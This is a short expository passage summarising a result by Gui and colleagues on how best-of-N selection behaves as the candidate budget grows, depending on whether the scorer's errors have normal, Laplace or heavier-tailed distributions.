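A rising curve can't be safely extrapolated beyond the largest budget tested. Gui and colleagues prove that whether it keeps rising depends on rare, large scoring errors. If the score is a bounded true quality plus independent errors, best-of-N keeps improving when the errors are normally distributed. It plateaus when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and with still heavier tails it eventually does no better than random choice. You can't tell from a small pool of candidates which case applies,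 because it seldom contains the large errors that distinguish them.
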